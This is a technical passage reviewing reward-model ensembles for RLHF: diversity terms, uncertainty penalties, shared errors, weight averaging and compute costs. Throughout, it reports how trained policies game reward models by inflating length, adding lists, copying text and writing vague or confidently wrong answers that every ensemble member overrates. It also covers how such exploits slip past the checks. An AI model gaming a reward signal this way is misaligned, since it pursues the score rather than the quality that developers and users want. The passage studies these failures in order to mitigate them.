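The nuclear norm ‖𝐀‖\* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm ‖𝐀‖F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rank of 𝐀, the number of independent directions among its rows, would be the ideal measure of variety, but it is hard to optimise, and the nuclear norm is a standard substitute. Dividing by the Frobenius norm stops training from raising the term just by making the weights larger. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √2 if they are equally long and at right angles.

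Five-member ensembles improved accuracy on held-out comparisons more for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters than for OPT with about 330 million. For Llama 2, accuracy was 68.5% with one fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% with an ordinary adapter ensemble and 72.0% with the diversity term added. For OPT, it was 69.4% with the single model and 69.7% with either ensemble.

The diversity term also made disagreement rise more gradually over the whole range of KL divergence from the starting policy. In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose quickly up to about 50 nats, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of overoptimised policies at 50 to 100 nats.

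Diversity alone did not prevent overoptimisation. When Zhai and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score of the diverse ensemble, the gold reward still rose and then fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean removed the decline. They mainly compared this complete method with training on one reward model, so the results of that comparison do not show how much of the improvement came from the diversity term.

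The term may also target the wrong kind of variety. Random rows in thousands of dimensions are already almost at right angles, so the term mostly prevents them from aligning during training. Members with very different weights can still make the same mistakes, because different features of a response often occur together. For example, one adapter might respond to length and another to the number of headings, and both would overrate a long, heavily formatted answer.

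The first part of the objective also trains only the mean. If one member's scores rise by some amount and another's fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same. Members can therefore disagree even about familiar responses, and their disagreement need not indicate missing data. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by giving each head its own loss.

### A good start or independent errors

*RewardUQ* compared an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight adapters and two methods that estimate uncertainty without training several members. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models and versions of them already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The main measure rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the estimated ranges for the two responses' rewards do not overlap.

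The size of the starting model and its earlier training affected the results more than the method did. Methods that kept the backbone frozen, including the ensemble of heads, gained the most from a backbone already tuned for reward modelling. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than methods that trained the network more deeply, such as adapters, presumably because a head can use only the features the backbone provides. Larger models brought diminishing returns on this measure, partly because they were more often confident when wrong.

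The pull towards random starting weights had a smaller role. The best settings found in the search included it for eight of the ten starting models, but not for the two smallest general-purpose ones.

These results come from a fixed set of comparisons, and *RewardUQ* did not train any policies. Every head inherits the mistakes of a tuned backbone, and a policy could exploit those mistakes without making the heads disagree. A shared backbone can therefore score better on a fixed test even if it would be more vulnerable during optimisation.

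Suppose the errors of members on a general-purpose backbone have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.3, while the errors of members on a tuned backbone have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off that Gleave and Irving described.

| | General-purpose backbone | Tuned backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one member | 2.00 | 1.00 |
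| Correlation between errors | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error variance of the mean of five | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Typical error of the mean | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Typical disagreement between members | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The tuned backbone gives the more accurate mean, so it is the better choice for an ensemble that only averages. But members built on it typically disagree by less than the error in their mean, so subtracting one standard deviation would often leave the reward too high. With the general-purpose backbone, disagreement exceeds the typical error and the same penalty is safer. A developer could use a larger penalty with the tuned backbone, but this works well only if members disagree more on the responses that the ensemble gets wrong. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, disagreement was only weakly related to error.

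Separate pretraining eases the conflict because each member gets a good but different starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of the suggestion to pretrain several smaller models. Five members with 770 million parameters each have 3.85 billion in total, compared with 3 billion for the single large model. Neither option was clearly better in best-of-n at this scale. The five smaller models had win rates of 85.0% on summaries and 79.2% on dialogue, compared with 85.3% and 77.9% for the large model.

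### Members that represent different people

So far, disagreement between members has meant uncertainty about a single true reward. Raters can also disagree because they want different things, and a standard ensemble tends to hide this. If 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, every member can learn the same small advantage for the short answer, so their predictions nearly match even though the raters are split.

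*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains members to represent differences in people's preferences. It calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the share of members (by weight) that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. For example, if 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, members with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. The method needs several people's votes on each comparison, but not their identities or any division into groups.

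A fairly small ensemble can come close to matching the share of people who prefer each response. Suppose we draw k people at random and build one member to match each person's preferences exactly. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share of members that score it higher has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five members are therefore enough to keep the average squared error to 0.01 or less. Halpern and colleagues prove that the required number of members grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error.

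In practice nobody knows each person's full preferences, so they train the members one after another:

1. Train the first member to predict the share of votes for each response.
2. Calculate how far the ensemble's current shares are from the actual votes.
3. Train a new member to predict the remaining error, then recalculate the weights of all the members.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the ensemble is large enough.

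All the members start from the same fine-tuned model and learn from the same comparisons. They differ because each has a different target, which avoids the need for separate pretraining or resampling.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on four datasets. Two to four members were enough to match the votes better than any single fixed ranking could, and the gains levelled off at around six members. If 70% of people prefer one response, a single ranking can only predict 0% or 100%, so its squared error is at least 0.09. Three equally weighted members can split two to one, which reduces the error to about 0.001. A single Bradley–Terry model could also predict a 70% preference, but training a policy on its scores would still optimise for only one ranking.

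Members that represent different people's preferences need different treatment during optimisation. More data should reduce disagreement that comes from uncertainty, but people with different preferences will still disagree. Penalising that disagreement would steer the policy away from any response that divides people, and taking the minimum reward across members would let even a small minority veto a response that most people want. Halpern and colleagues instead propose training a separate policy for each member, then showing users several answers, combining them, or letting users choose the policy that suits them.

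## Errors that all members share

Members that agree about a response can all be wrong about it, as with response C in the earlier example. The policy can then exploit the error without the ensemble detecting it. Developers need information from outside the ensemble to find such errors, and each way of getting it depends on assumptions that can fail.

### What disagreement leaves out

Write member j's error on a response as c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every member and uⱼ is that member's own. Suppose all these parts average zero and are independent. For J members, Afrin and Shihab show that

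- the error variance of the mean score is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the average disagreement is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

The first line is the earlier variance formula with Var(c) in place of ρs², and the second line does not contain c. The two lines add up to the error variance of a single member, so if the members' accuracy stays the same, the mean becomes less accurate as disagreement falls. The table shows this for five members that each have an error variance of one.

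| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Averaging can increase the shared error in the response we choose. In the earlier example with 100 responses and an error correlation of 0.5, a single reward model overrates its top response by 1.77, half of which is shared error. With five members, the individual error drops from 0.89 to 0.20, but the shared error rises from 0.89 to 0.99. This happens because averaging reduces the individual error in the scores, so selection depends more on both true quality and the shared error.

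In this example, the members' deviations from their mean are independent of the mean, so the average disagreement is 0.40 for both the chosen response and a random one. Penalising disagreement would therefore not help, even though the ensemble overrates the chosen response by 1.19.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

No cleverer statistic can extract the shared error from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any function h that gives each response a number and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. They replace the true quality q with q + h, and each member's error eⱼ with eⱼ − h. Each score is then

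(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ,

exactly as before. Anything we calculate from the scores alone must give the same result in both cases, although the error of the mean has changed by h. The condition that h averages zero only sets aside constant errors, which cannot change which response wins.

For example, suppose five members all give one response a score of 3 and another a score of 1. These scores may be correct, or both responses may have a true quality of 2, with every member overrating the first by one point and underrating the second by one point. The scores fit both explanations equally well, and adding members that score the same way would not help distinguish them.

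Extra assumptions can settle the question, but only if they are correct. CARE, which did no better than the mean in the maths audit, relies on such assumptions. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes by assuming that judges err independently given the correct label. It labelled 70.7% of the first set of sentence pairs correctly, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels, reached only 72.2%.

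Agreement is still some evidence that a label is correct. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these labels were correct, compared with 63.1% of the majority labels on the other items. But 9.1% of the unanimous labels were wrong, whereas the figure for independent judges would have been about 0.02%. Optimisation probably makes agreement even less reliable.

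### Reward hacks that survived ensembling

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the responses of trained policies with the preference data and picked out five features that had changed dramatically. They tracked these features while training policies on the mean of five separately pretrained reward models and on each model alone.

- **Lists:** in the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses did. Three of the five members had the same effect on their own.
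- **Length and copying:** summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The longest sequence of characters that appeared in the same order in both post and summary also doubled.
- **Missing detail:** when the reward measured factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This happened with every member.

Weak correlations in the preference data help explain the longer summaries and the copying. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more. Every member could learn these correlations, and the data did not show where they stop holding.

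Suppose five members raise a summary's score by 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35 points for every extra 100 characters. Within the range of lengths in the data, longer summaries are slightly better. Beyond that range, extra length doesn't improve a summary, but the members' scores keep rising at the same rates. If a summary is 1,000 characters longer than any in the data, the members add between 2.5 and 3.5 undeserved points, with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

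All the members reward length, though by different amounts. Subtracting one standard deviation from their mean still leaves 2.66 points of undeserved reward. Both the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion to length, so the penalty removes the incentive to write longer responses only if we subtract at least 8.8 standard deviations. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the members' length trends more similar and weaken the penalty further.

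Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

The lists need a different explanation, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The members may have learned to favour lists only for certain prompts, or to reward something that often comes with a list, such as apparent thoroughness.

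In the factuality task, the problem may be the goal itself. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source, so a short, vague summary can deserve a high consistency score. Rewarding consistency would then encourage such summaries no matter how many models the ensemble had, even if they measured consistency perfectly.

### Shared errors across model families

Mixing model families does not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers that 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give agreement rates of 13% and 33%.

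Ensemble members may make the same errors partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, averaging cannot remove an error that all members share.

Accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed. On the second leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link between the models. Choosing ensemble members from different developers is therefore an unreliable way to avoid shared errors.

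Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. The closest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the panel's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Reward models also share biases across families. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa. All five preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that began with an expression of doubt. Adding such doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. An ensemble of all five would probably keep this bias.

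The models did not all share the same length bias. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised them, so averaging might cancel some of the bias. But three of the five models came from the same training pipeline, so they are not a very diverse group.

Language models that judge responses against a rubric can have similar problems. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions. They reported response lengths for four judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The policy's average answer grew from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742, depending on the judge.

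Averaging a Google judge and a DeepSeek judge gave a benchmark score of 0.307, between their separate scores of 0.296 and 0.338. Removing the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreement raised the score to 0.347. This filter catches errors that only one judge makes, but it keeps every response that both judges overrate.

Another option is to average the weights of several reward models, which gives one model instead of an ensemble. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that a weight-averaged reward model did not stop a bias in the preference data from growing during training. If every model learns the same bias from the data, it is not obvious how averaging their weights would remove it.

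### Checks from outside the ensemble

An anchor is an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers, a human rater or a reward model kept out of the ensemble. As with the Llama-based reference model earlier, a single anchor's mistakes look like errors that all members share. Afrin and Shihab solve this with two anchors. Let Z be the error of the ensemble's mean, and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the anchors. The ensemble's score minus each anchor's score gives Z − η₁ and Z − η₂. If the three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, then

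E[(Z − η₁)(Z − η₂)] = Var(Z).

In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of one gave an estimate of 1.626. Two such anchors gave 0.623.

The result depends on the anchors having independent errors. If both anchors make the same error as the members, that error cancels out of both differences and the check does not detect it. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. Two language models from different developers would often be a poor choice because they can make similar errors.

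A statistical guarantee requires a great deal of data. Afrin and Shihab calculate an upper bound on the error variance from pairs of responses to the same prompt, which cancels any constant error for that prompt. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound adds

4·√(log(1/δ) / (2m))

to the estimate, where m is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. On maths problems, with 80 pairs and δ = 0.025, this added 0.61 to a typical estimate of 0.017. The resulting guarantee was useless for all 855 combinations of ensemble, aggregation rule and number of responses they tested. The added term shrinks with the square root of m, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

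Less strict estimates need far fewer pairs, because this bound uses only the possible range of the scores. But even with 100,000 pairs, the guarantee would cover only responses like those in the sample, and training can lead the policy to produce different ones.

Smaller checks can still reveal large errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose testing a reward model before training by scoring responses from the starting policy with both the reward model and a trusted measure. For the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the expected gold reward is approximately

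Σ r*(yᵢ)·exp(r(yᵢ)/β) / Σ exp(r(yᵢ)/β),

where r is the ensemble's reward and r* the trusted score. Their estimates of reward gains typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but took longer when the penalty was weak. This test cannot detect an exploit that never appears in the sample, so developers also need to audit the trained policy's own responses, especially those with the highest scores. Tracking simple features such as length is a cheap addition, but only if someone thinks to measure the right one.

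Human auditors may be a better check on the ensemble than additional language models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for nine language-model judges on the same tasks. However, if the ensemble learned a bias from its human raters, auditors who share that bias will not notice it.

### New labels for the policy's responses

Developers can also collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward models on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds of retraining, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could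 be optimised.

New labels can correct an error only if some comparisons contrast responses that exploit it with responses that do not. Suppose a reward model adds b points to any response with a list. When both responses contain lists, the difference between their scores is

(r₁ + b) − (r₂ + b) = r₁ − r₂,

so the comparison provides no information about b. If the policy already uses lists every time, all new comparisons will be of this kind. Including responses from earlier policies should restore the contrast.

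Hahm and colleagues found that repeated relabelling slowed the growth of a bias only in later rounds, and that response quality also improved more slowly. Relabelling also works only if raters can recognise the error. If they prefer confident wrong answers, additional labels will reinforce the bias.

### Staying close to the data

A KL penalty also limits how much the policy can exploit shared errors, but as with the rare exploits described earlier, a small change in the policy can be enough to exploit them. If the starting policy writes lists in 8% of responses, raising the share to 50% requires a KL divergence of only 0.61 nats, and raising it to 100% requires 2.5 nats. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the preference data also usually come from a different policy, so a policy that stays close to the starting policy may not be close to the data.

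They suggest looking for uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for distance from the preference data. With a Gaussian process, for instance, one can assume that only similar responses have related rewards. The uncertainty for a response unlike any in the data then returns to its level before training. In the length example, a penalty based on this uncertainty would apply to the extra 1,000 characters even if all five members had learned exactly the same trend.

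This approach needs a measure of distance based on differences that matter for quality, which is hard to define for text. It also penalises good but unusual responses, and does little about biases on familiar ones. Confident wrong answers, for example, may look much like the confident correct answers in the data.

### Correcting known biases

Developers can correct a bias directly once they know about it. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training with one OpenAI judge, the average response shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters. The benchmark score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, which suggests that the extra length had not improved the answers.

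Fein and colleagues instead remove biases from inside the reward model. For length, they compare the model's final-layer activations on long and concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then replace the activations h of each new response with

h − (pᵀh)·p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p before the model calculates the score. This reduced biases related to length, answer order and expressions of doubt, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer set of comparisons. After the correction for doubt, the models preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had judged wrongly.

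Attempts to remove a bias can also go too far. Several newer reward models trained on data selected to discourage verbosity sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Other biases were hard to correct, including a tendency to favour answers that agree with the user and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases overlap with real signs of quality and with one another, so removing a single direction may just redirect the bias.

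## What ensembles cost and how to make them cheaper

Training, storing and running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute and memory as using one. The total compute needed to train a policy rises by much less, because generating responses and updating the policy take the same amount as before. Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. Some designs reduce both by having members share most of their weights, but this also makes the members share more of their errors.

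### Training, storage and memory

Processing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2N operations in a network with N parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, with about 2N for the forward pass that produces the output and about 4N for working out how to change the weights.

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 comparisons, each between two responses, and each response with its prompt is 500 tokens long. Training one reward model on the whole dataset once means processing 100 million tokens, and training five means processing 500 million. Training the five one after another on the same machines takes longer than training one but needs no more memory. If the developer collects new comparisons while the policy trains, all five must be trained again each round, so four rounds require 20 training runs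 instead of the four needed for a single model.

Separate pretraining takes far more compute. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind pretrained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an openly available language model, on 4 trillion tokens, 40,000 times as many as in the example. A pretraining ensemble is therefore realistic mainly for developers who already have several suitable pretrained models.

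At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB and an ensemble of five takes 80 GB. Disk space on that scale is cheap, but accelerator memory is expensive, and the ensemble's weights would fill a common 80 GB accelerator. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, and a frozen copy of the starting policy takes another 16 GB. The total is 160 GB with one reward model and 224 GB with five, an increase of 40%. These figures leave out activations and any value network.

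This limit has affected actual experiments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three full 7-billion-parameter reward models, because PPO needed all of them in memory. (This is a different group from the one that developed AdvPO.)

Storing weights at lower precision saves memory without changing the ensemble's design. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version gets a short round of extra training to adapt it to the rounding. Reward models only run forward passes while the policy trains, so the same method should work for them. However, rounding adds errors that a policy might learn to exploit.

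### Scoring during policy training

Suppose the policy and every reward model have N parameters. The table counts the operations for each token of a response.

| Step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Generate the response | 2N |
| Compute its log-probability under the current and starting policies | 4N |
| Update the policy | 6N |
| Score it with one reward model | 2N |

The first three steps take 12N operations. Adding one reward model brings the total to 14N, and using five instead of one raises it by 57%, to 22N.

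This count applies when each response contributes to one update and there is no value network. It excludes the prompt and the extra compute that attention needs for long texts. Other setups give very different results.

| Setup | One member | Five members | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 14N | 22N | 57% |
| Value network as large as the policy | 22N | 30N | 36% |
| Four updates per response | 32N | 40N | 25% |
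| Reward models a tenth of the policy's size | 12.2N | 13N | 7% |
| Best-of-n, with no training | 4N | 12N | 200% |

Ensembles add relatively little computation when the reward models are much smaller than the policy, as in many of the early experiments. Sun and colleagues instead used 8-billion-parameter reward models with a 3-billion-parameter policy. On the basic count, using five of these reward models takes 2.2 times as many operations in total as using one.

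Using an ensemble may increase elapsed time by a smaller percentage than it increases the number of operations. A policy generates text one token at a time, and most of that time is spent moving weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. A reward model reads the whole finished response at once, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. If generation runs at a tenth of the efficiency of the other steps, it takes as long as 20N operations would elsewhere. Using five reward models instead of one then raises the total time from 32 to 40 units, or by 25%, even if they run one after another. With a separate accelerator for each member, the time might hardly rise at all, but the developer would have to pay for the extra hardware.

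Counting reward model training, the whole process takes 84% more operations with five members than with one, if the policy trains on a million 500-token responses and the reward models train once on the 100,000 comparisons above.

### What cheaper designs share

The next table compares ways of building a five-member ensemble from an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming 40 million weights per adapter. The last column again gives the total for policy training.

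| Design | What differs between members | Reward-model weights in memory | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full models | All weights | 80 GB | 22N |
| Heads on one backbone | Output layer | 16 GB | 14N |
| Adapters on one backbone | Small added weights and output layer | 16.4 GB | 22N |
| Monte Carlo dropout before the output layer | Which features are switched off | 16 GB | 14N |
| Laplace approximation | Output layer, described by a formula | 16.1 GB | 14N |
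| Weight averaging | Nothing after averaging | 16 GB | 14N |

### Several heads on one backbone

A linear head has one weight for each feature that the backbone computes, so extra heads add very little compute or memory. The main choice is whether to train the backbone along with them.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a shared backbone together with three heads and used the lowest score as the reward. They compared this with taking the lowest score from three full reward models. The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 epochs of PPO, the two ensembles led to similar gold rewards, and the policy trained with three heads avoided much of the decline that a single reward model produced.

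Training also took much less compute. The model with three heads needed one pass over the comparisons, while the full ensemble needed nine, three for each member. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three heads may be about the right number, because more could add noise rather than useful variety. They averaged their results over only three random seeds and used one dataset of instructions, so they could have missed a small advantage for the full ensemble.

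In their experiment on variance-weighted penalties, Banerjee and colleagues used a ten-member ensemble whose members shared one backbone. They trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained only the heads. The ensemble took up 9.34 GB on disk, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten full models, and had 20,480 trainable weights.

The first reward model took 51 hours to train on four GPUs, and the ten heads took another 7 hours. Ten full models would have taken about 510 hours at the same rate. The heads trained for half as many steps, and each step was about 3.6 times faster because training did not compute updates to the backbone.

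A frozen backbone also reduces the computation needed to use new labels. The developer can store the features of every response and retrain the heads without running the backbone again. Storing 4,096 features for each of 200,000 responses takes about 1.6 GB at 16-bit precision. However, new labels then cannot correct mistakes in the features.

Banerjee and colleagues found that the heads disagreed substantially. The heads also disagreed about the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so arbitrary offsets alone do not explain the disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues attribute it to limited data and randomness in training, but the heads' starting weights may explain much of it. With their optimiser and learning rate, a weight could move by only about 0.01 during the run, while random starting weights in a layer of this size are typically 0.01 to 0.02. The heads may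 therefore have kept much of their initial randomness even where the comparisons were informative. Longer training would remove that randomness, but heads that learn from the same features and comparisons would then tend to become more alike.

### Adapters

An adapter lets each member change how the backbone processes a response, so members can differ in their features as well as in their output layers. Zhang and colleagues expected a fully shared backbone to limit diversity too much, and compared adapters against heads and full models. Each ensemble averaged the scores of three members. GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline.

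Ensembles had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 samples, adapters and full models did best. In PPO, where the full ensemble did not fit, adapters did better than heads. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, policies trained with adapters averaged 4.35 ± 0.12 points and those trained with heads averaged 4.20 ± 0.10. This difference is too small to show which design is better. The mean and a lower confidence bound gave similar results.

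Adapters did not work well on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole backbone with three heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters on another. This requires an additional full training run. Ordinary adapters already tend to stay similar, and with this method every ensemble member also inherits any mistakes the backbone learned in the first stage.

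Adapters save memory but not much computation. Once an adapter changes the output of an early layer, all later layers receive different inputs, so each member needs its own forward pass. Because of the computation involved, *RewardUQ* tested adapters only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, but it tested heads on models with up to 32 billion.

A developer could reduce this computation by putting adapters only in the later layers. If the adapters start three-quarters of the way through the network, the members can share the first three-quarters of the computation. Five members then need the equivalent of 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 full forward passes instead of five. The members would all use the same early features, which probably reduces their diversity further.

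### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of a layer's activations at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on when the model scores a response. Each random pattern of missing activations acts as an ensemble member, and the spread of the scores estimates the uncertainty.

If dropout applies only to the features z just before a linear head with weights θ, the backbone runs once and each extra member costs almost nothing. With a dropout rate of p, and the usual rescaling of the remaining features, the variance of the score is

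(p/(1 − p)) · Σ θᵢ²zᵢ².

The number of similar responses in the training data does not appear in this formula. The data affect the variance only through the trained weights, so the variance can stay large for a familiar response and small for an unfamiliar one. Averaging the scores over many dropout patterns gives the score without dropout, so these members can measure disagreement, but averaging them brings no gain.

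The version in *RewardUQ* takes its reward from a policy trained with direct preference optimisation, and applies dropout just before the layer that predicts the next token. That layer is much larger than a reward head. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it has about 0.6 billion weights, so each extra member adds about 8% of a forward pass. If dropout were applied throughout the network, every member would need a full pass.

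### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

A Laplace approximation replaces the members with a formula. It treats the weights θ of a single linear head as uncertain and approximates their distribution, given the comparisons, by a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. For a response with features z, the reward and its standard deviation are

r = θᵀz and u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ w·(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

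The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that the label is correct. It is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2, meaning the model rates either response as equally likely to be the better one.

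Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and 99 comparisons in which the responses differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. If we leave out w, H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A response with features (1, 0) then has a standard deviation of 0.1, while one with features (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1. Unlike dropout, the formula directly measures how well the comparisons cover each feature. AdvPO's worst-case penalty uses a similar matrix.

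We could draw any number of heads from this distribution, so the formula is equivalent to an ensemble with unlimited heads. But the average of these heads is the trained head, so again, averaging does not help. The formula also covers only uncertainty about the head. If the backbone gives an exploit the same features as a good response, the formula gives both the same uncertainty.

Because w depends on the trained weights, every term in H changes when new labels change those weights, and the developer has to recalculate the whole sum. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out w, so that each new comparison only adds one term. Leaving it out makes the model overconfident. In the example, setting w to 1/4 would raise the standard deviation for the first feature from 0.10 to 0.20. A larger penalty can correct the overall scale, but easy and difficult comparisons still have equal influence.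 Even with this simplification, the Laplace approximation ranked highest in most of *RewardUQ*'s settings.

### Averaging the members' weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and merge them by averaging each weight across the models. The resulting weight-averaged reward model takes no more memory or compute to run than one member, but training it still takes as much compute as training a full ensemble.

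Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually fails, even if the networks compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden units, each of which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. The first unit multiplies its input x by 1 and has an output weight of 1. The second multiplies x by −1 and has an output weight of −1. Together they return x. A network with the same two units in the opposite order also returns x. But averaging the two networks weight by weight makes every weight zero, so the merged network always returns zero.

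Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model avoids this problem, because corresponding units keep similar roles and the weights stay fairly close together. Ramé and colleagues tested models on the straight line between two sets of fine-tuned weights φ₁ and φ₂. For any t from 0 to 1, they found that

accuracy((1 − t)·φ₁ + t·φ₂) ≥ (1 − t)·accuracy(φ₁) + t·accuracy(φ₂).

This property, called linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. WARM therefore cannot merge separately pretrained models, although these made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

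When the members' weights are close together, the merged model gives nearly the same scores as the members' mean. Write φ̄ for the average weights. Each member's score is approximately

r(x; φⱼ) ≈ r(x; φ̄) + ∇r(x; φ̄)·(φⱼ − φ̄).

The deviations φⱼ − φ̄ sum to zero, so the last term disappears when we average over the members. Merging therefore reduces variance much as averaging scores does.

### How WARM chooses its starting points

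The members need to be close enough to merge but different enough for merging to help. Ramé and colleagues first train a head while the backbone stays fixed, then start every member with that head. A random head would cause large and unnecessary changes to the backbone early in training. They then train the members on the comparisons in different orders, with slightly different learning rates and dropout rates.

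The reward models' backbones can also start from different points. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses before reward training. Ramé and colleagues save several versions during this one run, for instance after 8,000 and 12,000 steps, and train a reward model from each. This method, which they call Baklava after its diamond-shaped diagram, adds variety without an extra fine-tuning run. Averaging several versions from a single reward-training run takes even less compute, but it worked less well because early versions were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

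### Differences between averaging weights and scores

Weight averaging can also suppress patterns that only a few members learn. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. With many members, averaging their scores scales the feature's influence by pⱼ, while averaging their weights scales it by pⱼ². The factor is squared because the merged model must both detect the feature and use it, and averaging weakens both steps. A feature that 20% of runs learn keeps 20% of its influence in an ordinary ensemble but only 4% in a merged model.

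This helps if rare features mostly reflect wrong labels. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. But a bias that every run learns (pⱼ = 1) keeps its full influence, and a useful feature that few runs learn almost disappears.

### Results with WARM

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model supplied the preference labels and compared the final summaries. A policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Merging six reward models gave the best policy, which after 3,500 steps won 99.8% of comparisons against the starting policy.

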